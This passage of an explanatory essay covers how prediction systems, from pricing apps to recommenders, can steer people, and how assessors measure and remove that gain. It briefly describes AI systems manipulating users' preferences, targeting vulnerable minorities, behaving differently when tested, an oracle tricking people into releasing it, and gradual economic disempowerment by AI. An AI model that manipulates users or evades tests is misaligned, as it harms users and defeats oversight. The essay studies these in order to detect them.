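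An app can therefore also disguise a surcharge as a discount. It can raise both list prices by $1.79 and then give Ana a personal discount of $1.79 on soup. She now pays the old price for soup and $1.79 more for curry, as she would under the surcharge. We can detect this only by comparing her prices with a baseline fixed in advance, like Nozick's.

### Personalised prices

Personalised pricing uses data about individuals to set each person's price. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2025), has studied companies that sell tools for this. Its staff published early findings based on documents from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients, from grocers to online casinos. Their tools can estimate how likely a shopper is to buy in the next month or how sensitive they are to price, sometimes using data as detailed as mouse movements.

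One of the staff's examples is a pharmacy that sends discount codes to occasional buyers but not to regular customers, because the regulars will probably buy anyway. The regulars pay more because they are predictable, so one who understood the system would have a reason to shop less regularly. Ana, by contrast, pays a surcharge only when she departs from the forecast. An assessor can tell the two cases apart by checking whether people pay more for doing what the system predicted or for doing something else.

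Raising a price to earn more from customers can also make them harder to predict. Suppose a customer buys a $5 dish on 95% of days, and each extra dollar again lowers her log-odds of buying by one. At $6 she buys it on 87% of days. Average daily revenue rises from $4.75 to $5.25, while the forecaster's expected score falls from −0.199 to −0.377. A seller who wants only money would raise the price, but a predictor rewarded for accuracy would keep it low.

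The companies told the FTC that their tools increase revenue by 2–5% and margins by 1–4%, but these are sellers' claims. Many of the FTC staff's examples are hypothetical, and the study did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Some of the companies objected to the description of their tools as setting individual prices.

A field experiment gives better evidence of the effect on buyers. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used randomised prices at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter to build personalised ones, then tested those on new customers. They estimated that personalisation would raise profit by 19% over the best single price and leave customers worse off as a group, even though more than 60% of them would pay less. So an assessor can't judge such a system by whether most people pay less.

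The best-known recent price test is at Instacart, a grocery delivery company. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 437 shoppers in four cities put the same items from the same store into their carts at the same time. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. Consumer Reports, a partner in the investigation, reported that some prices differed by as much as 23% and estimated that the differences could cost a family more than $1,200 a year. The $1,200 figure is an extrapolation, and a shopper who was shown random prices would not get the high one every time.

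IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026) reports that Instacart said the prices were random tests unrelated to personal data, and that it ended the programme in December 2025. The investigation showed that shoppers saw different prices, but not that predictions about them were the reason. Random price tests are still relevant to an assessor because they are the best way to learn how strongly price affects people. A company that has run them knows roughly what surcharge would raise the chance of a customer making a particular choice from 60% to 90%.

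### What the new pricing laws cover

Since 10 November 2025, New York State has required most companies to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Insurers and regulated financial firms are exempt. The notice makes the practice less covert, but it doesn't show what other people pay, so Ana couldn't tell from the notice whether she was getting a surcharge or a discount.

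The US Federal Trade Commission said in August 2026 that it has no power to impose a blanket ban on personalised pricing. It proposed a policy under which failing to disclose the practice would probably count as unfair or deceptive.

Some states have gone further. Maryland's ban on personalised grocery prices took effect on 1 October 2026, but it applies only to higher prices and doesn't define a standard price. Consumer Reports objects that a shop can therefore call every price a discount, the same trick as in the example of Ana's soup. Connecticut and New Jersey have also passed bans, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey’s Fair Price Protection Act Prohibits Surveillance Pricing For Groceries* (2026). New Jersey's starts in August 2027.

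New York City's council passed a broader ban on 12 November 2026. As of late November, the mayor had said he would sign it, and a similar state bill was awaiting the governor's decision, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026). The city's bill would permit discounts based only on a customer's purchase history with the business. Ana's app would need only her order history to offer her cheaper soup, so this exemption could allow the $1.79 discount. The bill would also let customers ask which personal data a business used to set a price and how it used them, which would help anyone trying to work out the purpose of the price.

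### Pay that changes from trip to trip

Gig work platforms can also set individual terms for workers. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the law professor Veena Dubal describes platforms that pay people different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using changing formulas and detailed data about location, demand and behaviour. She based this largely on years of fieldwork with ride-hailing drivers in California, some of whom compared the job to gambling. One suspected that the app was withholding rides when he was close to earning a bonus. Uber disputed her account of how it sets fares. The drivers' experiences are good evidence of what it is like to work under the pay system, but they can't establish what the formula contains.

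Such a system can predict which offers a driver will accept, and use this to pay each driver as little as they will take, which is extraction. It can also predict how many drivers a district will have at a given hour. This gives the platform a real interest in regular behaviour from drivers, because passengers leave if no cars are available.

Bonuses are one way pay can produce that regularity. Suppose a driver gets an extra $60 for completing 30 trips in a week. With ten trips to go, the bonus adds an average of $6 to each remaining trip, but with one to go, it adds $60, so hardly anyone would stop there. If ordinary fares stay the same, the bonus is an offer, because a driver who goes home early still earns what they would have earned without it. If the platform has cut those fares to fund the bonus, drivers may need it just to earn what they used to, and it works much more like the surcharge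 on curry.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing. Drivers' pay fell, Uber's share rose, drivers spent more time waiting, and jobs and pay became less predictable for them. This is good evidence that money moved from drivers to the platform, though the drivers volunteered their data and may not be typical. It doesn't show whether the drivers' behaviour became easier to forecast.

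### Insurance priced on monitored driving

Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device or phone app record how they drive. The insurer uses the recordings to predict claims, so a driver who often brakes hard or drives late at night may get a smaller discount. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a voluntary scheme at a large US insurer. Safer drivers were more likely to join, and those who joined became about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them.

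The paper is unusually helpful because it separates the insurer's learning who was already careful from people's driving more carefully for the prospect of a discount. Fewer claims save the insurer money whether or not it can forecast them, and they are also easier to forecast. If a driver's chance of a claim fell from 5% to 3.5%, an honest forecaster's expected score would improve from −0.199 to −0.152. But the insurer collected its records while people had a special reason to be careful, so the records may be a poor guide to how the same people drive later.

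Most people would welcome this kind of pressure, since it prevents crashes. It is harder to defend when the person can't respond to it. A nurse on night shifts, for example, may pay more for driving at night but have no other way to get to work.

In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors of selling data about people's driving without their informed consent, and said that the data had affected their insurance. Drivers who don't know they are being monitored may pay more, but they have no reason to brake more gently, so the higher price can't make their driving more regular.

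### Scores that decide who gets credit or work

A credit score typically estimates the chance that someone will fall seriously behind on their payments in the next two years or so. A person with a bad score pays a higher interest rate or gets no loan. The higher rate can help cause the default that the lender predicted. If the lender refuses the loan, nobody tests the prediction, as with the action that Othman and Sandholm's adviser talked its client out of.

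In *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman studied a South African lender that encouraged its staff to approve a random selection of applicants who had narrowly failed its normal criteria. These applicants ended up better off on a range of measures than similar applicants who were not selected, and there was some evidence that the loans made a profit. The lender's normal criteria had therefore been turning away people who would have benefited, and the lender couldn't have learned this from its ordinary records.

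The need to avoid losses gives lenders a reason to prefer steady borrowers. But the most predictable customer isn't always the most profitable. Someone who pays off a credit card in full every month is very easy to predict but pays no interest.

When employers use hiring scores, an applicant who doesn't fit may lose the interview. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports experiments with more than 13,000 participants, in which people who thought an AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human assessor. If every applicant does this, their answers become more alike and easier to predict, but probably less informative about who would do the job well. An employer gains nothing from that uniformity because it wants good workers, but a testing company might benefit if its client judged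 it on how consistent the answers were.

An applicant rejected because of one employer's score loses only that job. If most employers in a town buy the same score, the people rejected because of it may have no adequate alternatives left, which is the condition Raz cared about. Some law now limits how employers can use such systems on people they have already hired. A California bill signed on 30 September 2026 forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems for decisions about discipline and dismissal, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

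### Designed pressure and side effects

Prices can make Ana predictable even if nobody intends them to. A restaurant may charge more for curry because its ingredients have become more expensive. Software that sets prices to raise revenue may charge more for curry because curry lovers will pay extra and those who won't will switch to soup. In either case, Ana's order history could look the same as if the owner had added the surcharge to improve the forecasts.

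The size of the surcharge can help tell these cases apart. In the logit model, the app makes the most money with a surcharge of about $1.20, at which Ana orders soup 83% of the time and the app collects about 20 cents per lunch. At $1.79, she orders soup 90% of the time, but the app collects only 18 cents. An owner interested only in money would charge $1.20. An owner who charges $1.79 gives up 2 cents per lunch, perhaps to make her choices more regular. An ordinary mistake about her tastes could also explain such a small gap, so this evidence is useful only across many customers.

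A better test is to change the suspected reason for the surcharge and see whether the surcharge changes. If it covers the cost of ingredients, it should fall when they get cheaper. If the owner removes forecasting accuracy from the pricing software's objective, a surcharge that was there to improve forecasts should shrink, and one that was there to raise revenue should stay.

Ana pays the same surcharge whatever the reason for it, so the assessment should include side effects too. The EU's rule on exploiting economic vulnerability likewise covers both effects and objectives. But the remedy depends on the cause. Removing the reward for accurate predictions won't remove a surcharge that exists to make money, and limiting prices won't stop the app from moving curry to the second page.

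### Economic dependence on AI

The largest side effect anyone has proposed would come from no particular company's pricing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary competition could leave people with less and less say over what the economy produces, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Their argument about the economy runs as follows:

1. The economy mostly serves people because it depends on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour.
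2. AI may come to do almost all mental work better or more cheaply than people. Earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people others to move to.
3. Companies that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't, so even reluctant companies would hand work and decisions to AI.
4. Wages would then stop being the main way that people get money. Without large-scale redistribution, households would have less to spend, and boycotts and strikes would lose much of their force.

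Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain comfortable, perhaps through investments or a universal basic income, but control a shrinking share of economic activity. In a more extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities. They support this with economic reasoning and a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse, but they offer no direct evidence that the process has begun.

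One objection is that people can have consumer choice without wages, as pensioners do through savings and a legal claim to an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that such claims may not last, since a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Anyone who expects democratic institutions to hold will find this the weakest step in the argument, but it will most worry those who think governments listen mainly because they need workers and taxpayers.

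Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected on LessWrong that this kind of failure seems implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what it is meant to do, because people could then use AI systems to protect their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues deny that this would be enough, because competition could still push owners to cut people out even if each system served its owner faithfully. Greenblatt's objection is strong for people who can afford good representation, but weaker for those whose only asset is their labour.

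The paper also calls labour's share of US GDP remarkably stable for over a century, but *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) found that the share had fallen in most countries since the early 1980s. Consumers kept choosing what to buy throughout that period, which shows that consumer choice can survive a moderate decline in labour's share, but not that it would survive the near disappearance of paid work.

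The logit model suggests how economic dependence could make people more predictable, though Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that it does. Imagine a poorer customer with Ana's tastes, whose log-odds shift by three units per dollar because she has so little money. A 60-cent surcharge moves her from a 60% chance of choosing soup to 90%. Her expected loss is only 14 cents per lunch, compared with Ana's 41, although the app changes just as many of her lunches. Adding up losses in dollars therefore makes the same interference look smaller when it affects poorer people, so an assessor should also report the number of changed choices.

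## Measuring the interference in a running system

To count the choices an app has changed, an assessor has to know what people would have chosen without it. Once Ana has ordered from a menu that hides the curry, nobody can directly observe what she would have ordered from the ordinary one. The best substitute is to decide at random who gets the app's usual treatment and then compare the groups' choices.

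### Live and silent prediction

A silent prediction is a forecast that the app records but that nobody sees or acts on. The test works like this:

1. Freeze the app, so that everyone gets the same version.
2. Assign customers at random to a live group or a silent group.
3. Let the app work as usual in the live group. Give the silent group a menu in a fixed or random order at standard prices, and keep the forecasts from both the customers and the kitchen.
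4. Compare how often the forecasts were right in each group. Also work out how often someone would have been right in the silent group by always guessing the most popular dish.

Suppose guessing is right 60% of the time, silent prediction 75% and live prediction 90%. The app cannot have influenced the silent group's choices, so the 15-point gain over guessing comes from learning. The further 15-point gain with live prediction comes from the app's effect on people.

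Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give the general form of this split. They write *R*(*φ*, *θ*) for the error that model *θ* makes on people who are living with model *φ*. The error of model *θ* once it is in use is then

*R*(*θ*, *θ*) = *R*(*φ*, *θ*) + [*R*(*θ*, *θ*) − *R*(*φ*, *θ*)].

Learning reduces *R*(*φ*, *θ*), the error on people whom the new model has not yet affected. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by the model's effect on them. If *φ* stands for the silent arrangement, the example becomes 10% = 25% − 15%.

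The version of Ana's app that learned about the weather would be right 90% of the time in both groups. The version that hides the curry and always forecasts soup would be right 90% of the time in the live group and 60% in the silent group.

A frozen app may also do badly in the silent group because its training data included nobody with an ordinary menu. To check, the assessor can train a second copy on some of the silent group's records and test it on the rest. If the copy is right 85% of the time and the frozen app 75%, the missing training data accounts for 10 points of the 15-point gap between the groups, and the app's effect on people accounts for only 5.

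Even a real effect on people may be harmless. Suppose the app tells customers how spicy each dish is. People who used to order almost at random find out what they like and settle into regular habits. The forecasts improve because the app changed what people do, but it did so by giving them useful information. To measure this effect, the assessor could give a third group the plain menu with the spice ratings added. If the app's accuracy in that group is 87%, the ratings account for 12 points of the 15-point gain, and the assessor needs to explain only the other 3.

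Using forecasts can also make them less accurate. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a system that forecasts who will be unemployed for a long time. People forecast to be at high risk are more likely to get a place in a training programme, and if the programme works, they find jobs sooner. The forecasts then look worse in live use than when they are withheld, because the system is helping people find work.

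*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes something close to a silent group for medicine, a set of patients whose treatment the risk score does not guide. Without them, an updated score would learn from patients whose outcomes the old score had already changed. A larger holdout set improves the update but leaves more patients without the benefit of the score. The paper works out the best size, using as its example a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A lunch app can use a large silent group because seeing a plain menu does people little harm.

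Comparing accuracy can miss steering. Suppose the app has learned about the weather and also hides the curry. In the silent group it is right on 90 days in 100. In the live group it forecasts soup every day and is again right on 90, although it has changed 30 lunches. The logarithmic score does improve here, as the earlier calculation showed, so the assessor should also compare that score and the choices themselves.

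### How many people a comparison needs

If chance alone decides who is in which group, the difference in what the groups order is an unbiased estimate of the app's average effect. The number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who order soup in the two groups. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table assumes that each person contributes one choice and that 60% of the silent group order soup.

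| Effect of the app | Change in the average | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes 30 points more likely to order soup | 30 points | 29 |
| Everyone becomes 5 points more likely | 5 points | 1,470 |
| Only 2% of people are affected, by 30 points each | 0.6 points | 104,000 |

The 2% case matters because the language models that Williams and Carroll trained learned to target a minority of that size. An average over all customers would almost certainly hide the effect on that minority. If the assessor knew which customers were vulnerable, 29 of them in each group would be enough, or about 1,450 customers per group in total.

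Usually the assessor has to search for the people affected. Testing 50 subgroups at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms even if the app affected nobody. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per subgroup fixes this but raises the requirement to 63 people from each subgroup, or about 3,150 customers per group. That is still far below 104,000, but it works only if one of the subgroups roughly matches the people affected. If they are spread evenly over all 50, each subgroup shows the same 0.6 points as the whole population.

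Another way is to randomise days instead of people. For Ana, 29 days with the ordinary menu and 29 with the app's menu would be enough, as long as one day's menu doesn't influence the next day's order. If the app affects 200 of 10,000 customers, this test would flag about 160 of them, along with about 490 people the app doesn't affect. Repeating the test on everyone flagged would leave about 128 real cases and 25 false ones.

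### Performative power

These comparisons measure what an app did. Hardt and his co-authors wanted to measure how much a company could do, which they call its performative power. It is defined as

*P* = sup<sub>*f* ∈ *F*</sub> (1/|*U*|) Σ<sub>*u* ∈ *U*</sub> E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))].

*U* is a set of people, and *F* is the set of actions open to the company, such as putting a new model into use. *z*(*u*) is some fact about person *u* as things stand, and *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) is what it would be if the company took action *f*. The distance between them measures how much the action changes that person. The formula averages this distance over everyone for each action, then takes the largest average ("sup", for supremum).

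For the lunch app, *z* could be the share of days on which a customer has soup. If hiding the curry raises everyone's share from 60% to 90%, the app's performative power is at least 0.30. An experiment on one action gives only a lower bound, because an untested action could have a larger effect.

Low performative power is evidence that a company gains little accuracy by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company that takes account of its model's effect on people can reduce its error by at most 4*LP* compared with ordinary training, where *P* is its performative power and *L* is the fastest rate at which the error can change as people change. High performative power is weaker evidence that a company gains a lot, since it may not use its power over its customers, or may use it for something other than accuracy.

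In a simplified market model, they also find that a company has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, and less when people have good alternatives. If two companies offer perfect substitutes, neither has any power. So the assessor should ask whether Ana could easily order lunch elsewhere. Pettit would ask this too, though for a different reason.

The average effect depends heavily on the choice of *U*. If an app affects 2% of its customers by 30 percentage points each, the average effect is 0.006 across all customers and 0.30 across the vulnerable 2%.

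### An experiment on online search

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power without help from the search companies. They built Powermeter, a Chrome extension that rearranges the results of a Google or Bing search before the user sees them. For each Google search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide the advertisements or shopping boxes, or hide these and also swap the top two results. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks with the extension installed.

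On Google, the first result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it was swapped with the second, a drop of about 44%. When it was moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. On pages with a shopping box, moving down one place, combined with the advertisements and boxes on the page, reduced its clicks by 66%. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, but the result Google had ranked first got more clicks at the top than other results did there, so people were responding to relevance as well as position.

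These are large effects for such small changes. The researchers tried to keep participants from noticing the changes, which took about 40 milliseconds, and excluded each person's first four days, when knowing about the study might have changed their behavior. However, the participants were personal contacts of the researchers, and only about 600 of the searches were on Bing. The experiment also measured where people clicked, not how well anyone could predict their clicks, so it shows that search engines can steer people, but not that they do so to make people predictable.

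To estimate a search engine's power over a website's total traffic, the assessor has to allow for visits from elsewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) repeat an example in *Performative Prediction* in which 80% of a shopping site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those come while the site is among the top two results. They assume a 66% loss of clicks for the first position and a fifth less for the second, and cautiously use the smaller figure for both. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. A company needs both strong influence over its users and a large share of their activity to have this much power.

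An operator can run such an experiment more easily than an outsider can. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes one at Thumbtack, where customers search for local professionals. Half of the searches kept their normal results. In the other half, the company picked one of 11 pairs of positions at random and swapped the professionals in them. The company could then compare the two halves to see how much the swaps hurt the business.

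### Whether tastes have shifted

Moving the curry back to the first page may restore Ana's old orders, or she may have lost her taste for it by then. A direct test is to give the live and silent groups the same plain menu for a few weeks after the experiment. If the live group still orders more soup, its tastes or habits have probably changed.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict such changes before a new recommender goes into use. Their method has three steps:

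1. Train a model on past records of what users saw and what they chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule turns these into the probability of each choice.
2. Simulate the new recommender. The model predicts a choice, adds it to the user's record, updates the estimated preferences and repeats.
3. Compare the result with a baseline. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender at all.

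One measure of distance is how well the items a user chose would have suited the baseline preferences. If Ana has come to love soup, her soup lunches score badly against her old tastes, even though they suit her present ones.

The test of the method used simulated users who choose less randomly when they have certain preferences. A recommender can get more engagement from users who choose more predictably, so it has an incentive to change users' preferences. The table shows how well the recommended items matched each set of users' preferences (higher is better). Training rewarded the penalised versions on all three measures, and the others only on the match with current preferences.

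| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Looks far ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scored highest when judged by the tastes it had given its users, and lowest when judged by either baseline. The penalty greatly reduced the shift in tastes. It also lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of almost 30%, which Carroll and his co-authors call slight but a company would certainly notice.

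These figures use the simulated users' true preferences. When the team used preferences estimated from records, the far-sighted recommender without a penalty scored 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by the random baseline, although both true scores were negative. The penalised version still scored higher. Estimated preferences may therefore help an owner choose between two recommenders, but they could make a harmful one look acceptable.

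Neither baseline is ideal. Measuring from initial preferences counts even welcome changes against the recommender. Random recommendations also influence people, and few people would choose them. Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty will sometimes apply to harmless changes. They tested their method only on simulated users, in a world they had designed so that a far-sighted recommender would change tastes. The method also depends on assuming the right rule for how preferences lead to choices.

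### Whether what people wanted made any difference

A reader of Armstrong's *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* proposed testing for manipulation by checking whether a shopper would end up with blue shoes whatever he wanted at the start. On this view, a system that doesn't manipulate people increases their knowledge and lets their choices depend on their preferences. An assessor can measure that dependence by asking people what they want before the system shows them anything.

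Suppose Ana writes down each morning which dish she wants, somewhere the app can't see. She wants soup on 60 days and curry on 40, and with the ordinary menu she gets what she wants. When the app hides the curry, she has soup on all 60 days when she wanted soup and on 30 of the 40 when she wanted curry. Her chance of having soup used to be 100 percentage points higher on days when she wanted it than on days when she wanted curry, and now it is 25 points higher. If the difference fell to zero, her lunch would no longer depend on what she wanted. Because writing down a wish may itself make people stick to it, the assessor should ask only a random half of the customers to do so and check whether the others order differently.

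A low figure doesn't prove manipulation, as the reply about the shop that stocks only blue shoes shows. If the kitchen has run out of curry, or the app correctly warns that today's curry is unsafe, everyone will have soup whatever they wanted. The assessor can check whether the message depends on the facts. An honest app would stop sending the warning once the curry was safe. One that was steering people might keep sending it, or send it only to customers whose orders were hard to predict. As with responsiveness to reasons, the figure can be the same for a hidden dish as for a surcharge.

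Another reader objected that the test relies on people's ability to work out what they would otherwise have wanted, which a system could also manipulate. After a year of menus that put soup first, Ana may honestly write "soup" every morning, and her wishes would then match her lunches perfectly. The proposer answered that the test was meant to help people think more clearly about manipulation, and didn't have to withstand every clever attempt to defeat it. That is fair if nobody treats a good result as proof that the system isn't manipulating people. Recording what new customers want before they have used the app also helps, as does letting someone with no stake in the app choose the comparisons.

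### The entropy of choices over time

An assessor who has only order histories can still track how varied each person's choices are, usually by measuring their entropy. For Ana, entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.325 when soup's share of her orders rises from 60% to 90%. An agent that learns about the weather becomes less uncertain about what she will order, but this doesn't change the entropy of her orders, so a fall in that entropy means her behaviour has changed.

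In *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, Xu, Ding and Li (2026) convert entropy into an effective number of options, *e*<sup>*H*</sup>, for long catalogues. For Ana, this number falls from 1.96 to 1.38 when the app hides her curry. They use its inverse as a lower bound on the best possible forecaster's accuracy, and suggest tracking predictability over successive periods without retraining a forecaster each time.

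Their method avoids a problem with the older approach, which relies on Fano's inequality and requires the total number of options. If someone is equally likely to choose any of five videos, the best possible forecast is right 20% of the time, and the inverse of the effective number is also 20%. Fano's inequality gives an upper limit of 20% if the catalogue holds only those five videos, but about 83% if it holds 1,000. An operator could therefore make its users look naturally predictable by counting videos they would never watch.

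Short records cause a different error by making choices look less varied than they are. If Ana has 20 dishes to choose from and the record covers only 30 lunches, calculating her entropy from the observed shares will underestimate it by roughly 0.3. The assessor should compare periods with the same number of choices and calculate entropy separately for each person. If half of the customers always have soup and the others always have curry, the combined orders look as varied as possible, although each customer is completely predictable.

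Even a carefully measured fall in entropy proves little by itself. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that large changes in predictability often reflect changes in the environment, such as natural disasters that affect people's movements. Ana's entropy could fall because of a warm spring. If only 10 days in 100 were cold instead of 40, she would order soup about 84% of the time and her entropy would fall to 0.444, a drop about two thirds as large as hiding the curry would cause. Steering can also leave entropy unchanged, for instance if it moves her from 60% soup to 60% curry. The measure is much more informative when the assessor compares the live group with a silent group over the same period, because both groups have the same weather.

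### When the comparison itself fails

Randomised comparisons usually assume that what happens to one person doesn't affect another. If the live group stops ordering curry, the kitchen may cook less of it, and the silent group will find it sold out. Both groups then eat more soup, and the difference between them understates the effect. Assigning whole offices or towns to one group reduces this spillover but requires more people, because colleagues tend to eat alike. With offices of 20 people and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' choices, the number needed per group rises from 1,470 to about 2,870.

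Some effects appear only at full scale. *Performative Learning Theory* uses the example of a company that tries out a routing app in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The app's route predictions can cause traffic jams that make the predictions wrong. A road may stay clear when the app recommends it to a few hundred drivers but fill up when everyone gets the same recommendation.

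Other effects take time to appear. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) examined platform experiments that lasted over three weeks on average and whose estimated effects settled only as they ran longer. A change in taste could easily take longer than that to appear, and the sample-size formula gives the number of people to watch, not how long to watch them.

Long use causes the opposite problem, because the system may have already influenced every customer. Suppose years of menus with soup at the top have taught Ana to order soup 90% of the time, even from a plain menu. If she joins the silent group, the forecasts for her will be right 90% of the time there too, and the result of earlier steering will look like learning. Recruiting new customers avoids this, as does keeping a random group away from each new feature from the day it starts.

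Without a random group, an assessor has to rely on statistical adjustment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists one method that adds the model's own forecasts to the information used to predict what people will do. If the forecasts improve the prediction even after accounting for their inputs, they may be influencing people. But the method works only if the data allow the effect of a forecast to be separated from the effect of its inputs. Two customers with the same data normally get the same forecast, so there may be nobody to compare.

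Customers' own reports miss hidden influence, but the assessor can correct for people's tendency to say yes by asking the silent group too. If 30% of the live group and 28% of the silent group say that the app influenced them, only the 2-point difference could reflect the app's influence.

A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution until they ended. A predictor could do the same without anyone intending it, if its data show which customers are in the test. Tests before release, like those Krueger and colleagues built, are especially vulnerable to this. In a live experiment, the assessor should keep the group labels out of the app's data and look at the menus customers actually received.

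Most outside assessors never get to measure interference in a running system. Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on the four axes of manipulation, observe that owners rarely let researchers study deployed recommenders, since the findings could damage the owners' reputation. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) adds that outsiders don't know how platforms design their own experiments. Researchers have instead used laboratory surveys, simplified copies of platforms and simulations, each of which sacrifices some realism or control. The paper explores field experiments on open platforms as an alternative.

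A browser extension like Powermeter lets outsiders change what volunteers see and compare their choices. It can't separate learning from steering without the forecasts, which only the operator has. A log of every forecast, recorded before the person chose, is therefore the most useful thing to request, along with what the app showed them and what they then did.

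## Removing the gain from interference, and checking that it is gone

An owner who learns that an app gains from steering users can change the app's scoring, its training data, or what it tells users. Each remedy depends on assumptions that may not hold, so an assessor has to check the result as well as the design.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody read

A forecast cannot earn credit for its own effects if the owner scores it only when it had none. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a design on this idea, the counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. They assumed the worst about it, namely that at least one of its possible answers would trick people into releasing it. The design works like this:

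1. The oracle forecasts some quantity *F*, and its answer is *o*.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" happens and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule *S*.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is *R* = *I*<sub>*E*</sub> *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I*<sub>*E*</sub> is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if not. Only unread answers can be rewarded, and an unread answer cannot change *F*. The best answer is therefore E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the forecast. Ana's chance of ordering soup was 0.3 + 0.5*p* after she read a forecast of *p*, but it is 60% if she doesn't read one, so the app no longer gains by announcing 82%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same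 result with a diagram in which no arrow leads from the actual world to the reward, so the incentive to influence the actual world disappears.

The drawback is that the forecast describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. For example, a company that would have made 6 got a forecast of 6 and then made 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An owner who sells published forecasts may well abandon the design. But the design is still useful to people who ask about future risks because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, they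 hope to prevent what the forecast describes.

The design needs automatic scoring that is hard to manipulate. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone gives the treatment even when nobody has read the forecast. The owner must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, since collecting 1,000 scored forecasts takes 100,000 questions if one forecast in 100 is erased. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. This avoids the wait, but the model must then correctly predict what people would do without the forecast.

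If the app also arranges the menu, the scored days need a standard menu and standard prices, like those of the silent group in the measurement test, as well as a hidden forecast. If the forecast is hidden but the curry is still on the second page on those days, the app scores −0.325 instead of −0.673, as before. The app also must not be able to tell which days are scored, because then nothing would reward honest forecasts on the other days. To check this, an assessor can compare the forecasts for the live and silent groups. If people were assigned to the groups at random and the groups are large, the two sets of forecasts should be similar.

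Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a short list that people consider safe. A system that can only answer "soup" or "curry" cannot write Ana a persuasive essay. But she reads the answer before she orders, so the prediction can still be self-fulfilling. They say the worst questions for this design are those where naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely.

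### Training only on past data

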